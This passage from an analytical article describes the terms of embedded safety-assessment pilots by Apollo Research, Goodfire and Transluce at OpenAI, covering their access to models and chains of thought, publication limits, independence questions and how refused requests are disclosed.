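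| Transluce | quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | safety case documents | not listed |

An entry of "not listed" does not mean that OpenAI has refused. It means that a reader can't assume the assessor checked the matter.

Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that the team may publicly explain the limits of its work. Those limits would affect claims about a model's design. If an engineer tells Apollo that a model runs its layers twice, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. A formal attestation makes the company answerable for the statement, whereas an engineer making a casual remark might have misremembered. But the rule lets OpenAI keep a true statement out of the report by declining to attest to it, unless Apollo can find other evidence.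 Apollo may still say that OpenAI declined.

Goodfire is the only one of the four whose published role centres on internals. It will use its own interpretability platform on OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make safety improvements, and will publish findings as the work progresses. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Goodfire's independence is also open to question, because it has backing from Anthropic and The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying it. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which counts somewhat in its favour. Its findings could still be correct and useful, but it is important that another team confirm them, given the objection that several explanations may fit the same network, and that team would need similar access.

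Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can query a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and read their raw chains of thought. They can also review selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents. Transluce takes no payment and says its access is not "employee-like". It may not publish results about internal-only models, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. New architectures first appear in internal prototypes, so if a prototype's reasoning had become unreadable, Transluce could not tell the public.

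Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The final report will list what Transluce requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected the conclusions. If OpenAI refused a request to read a model's activations, the public would at least know that Transluce had not examined them.
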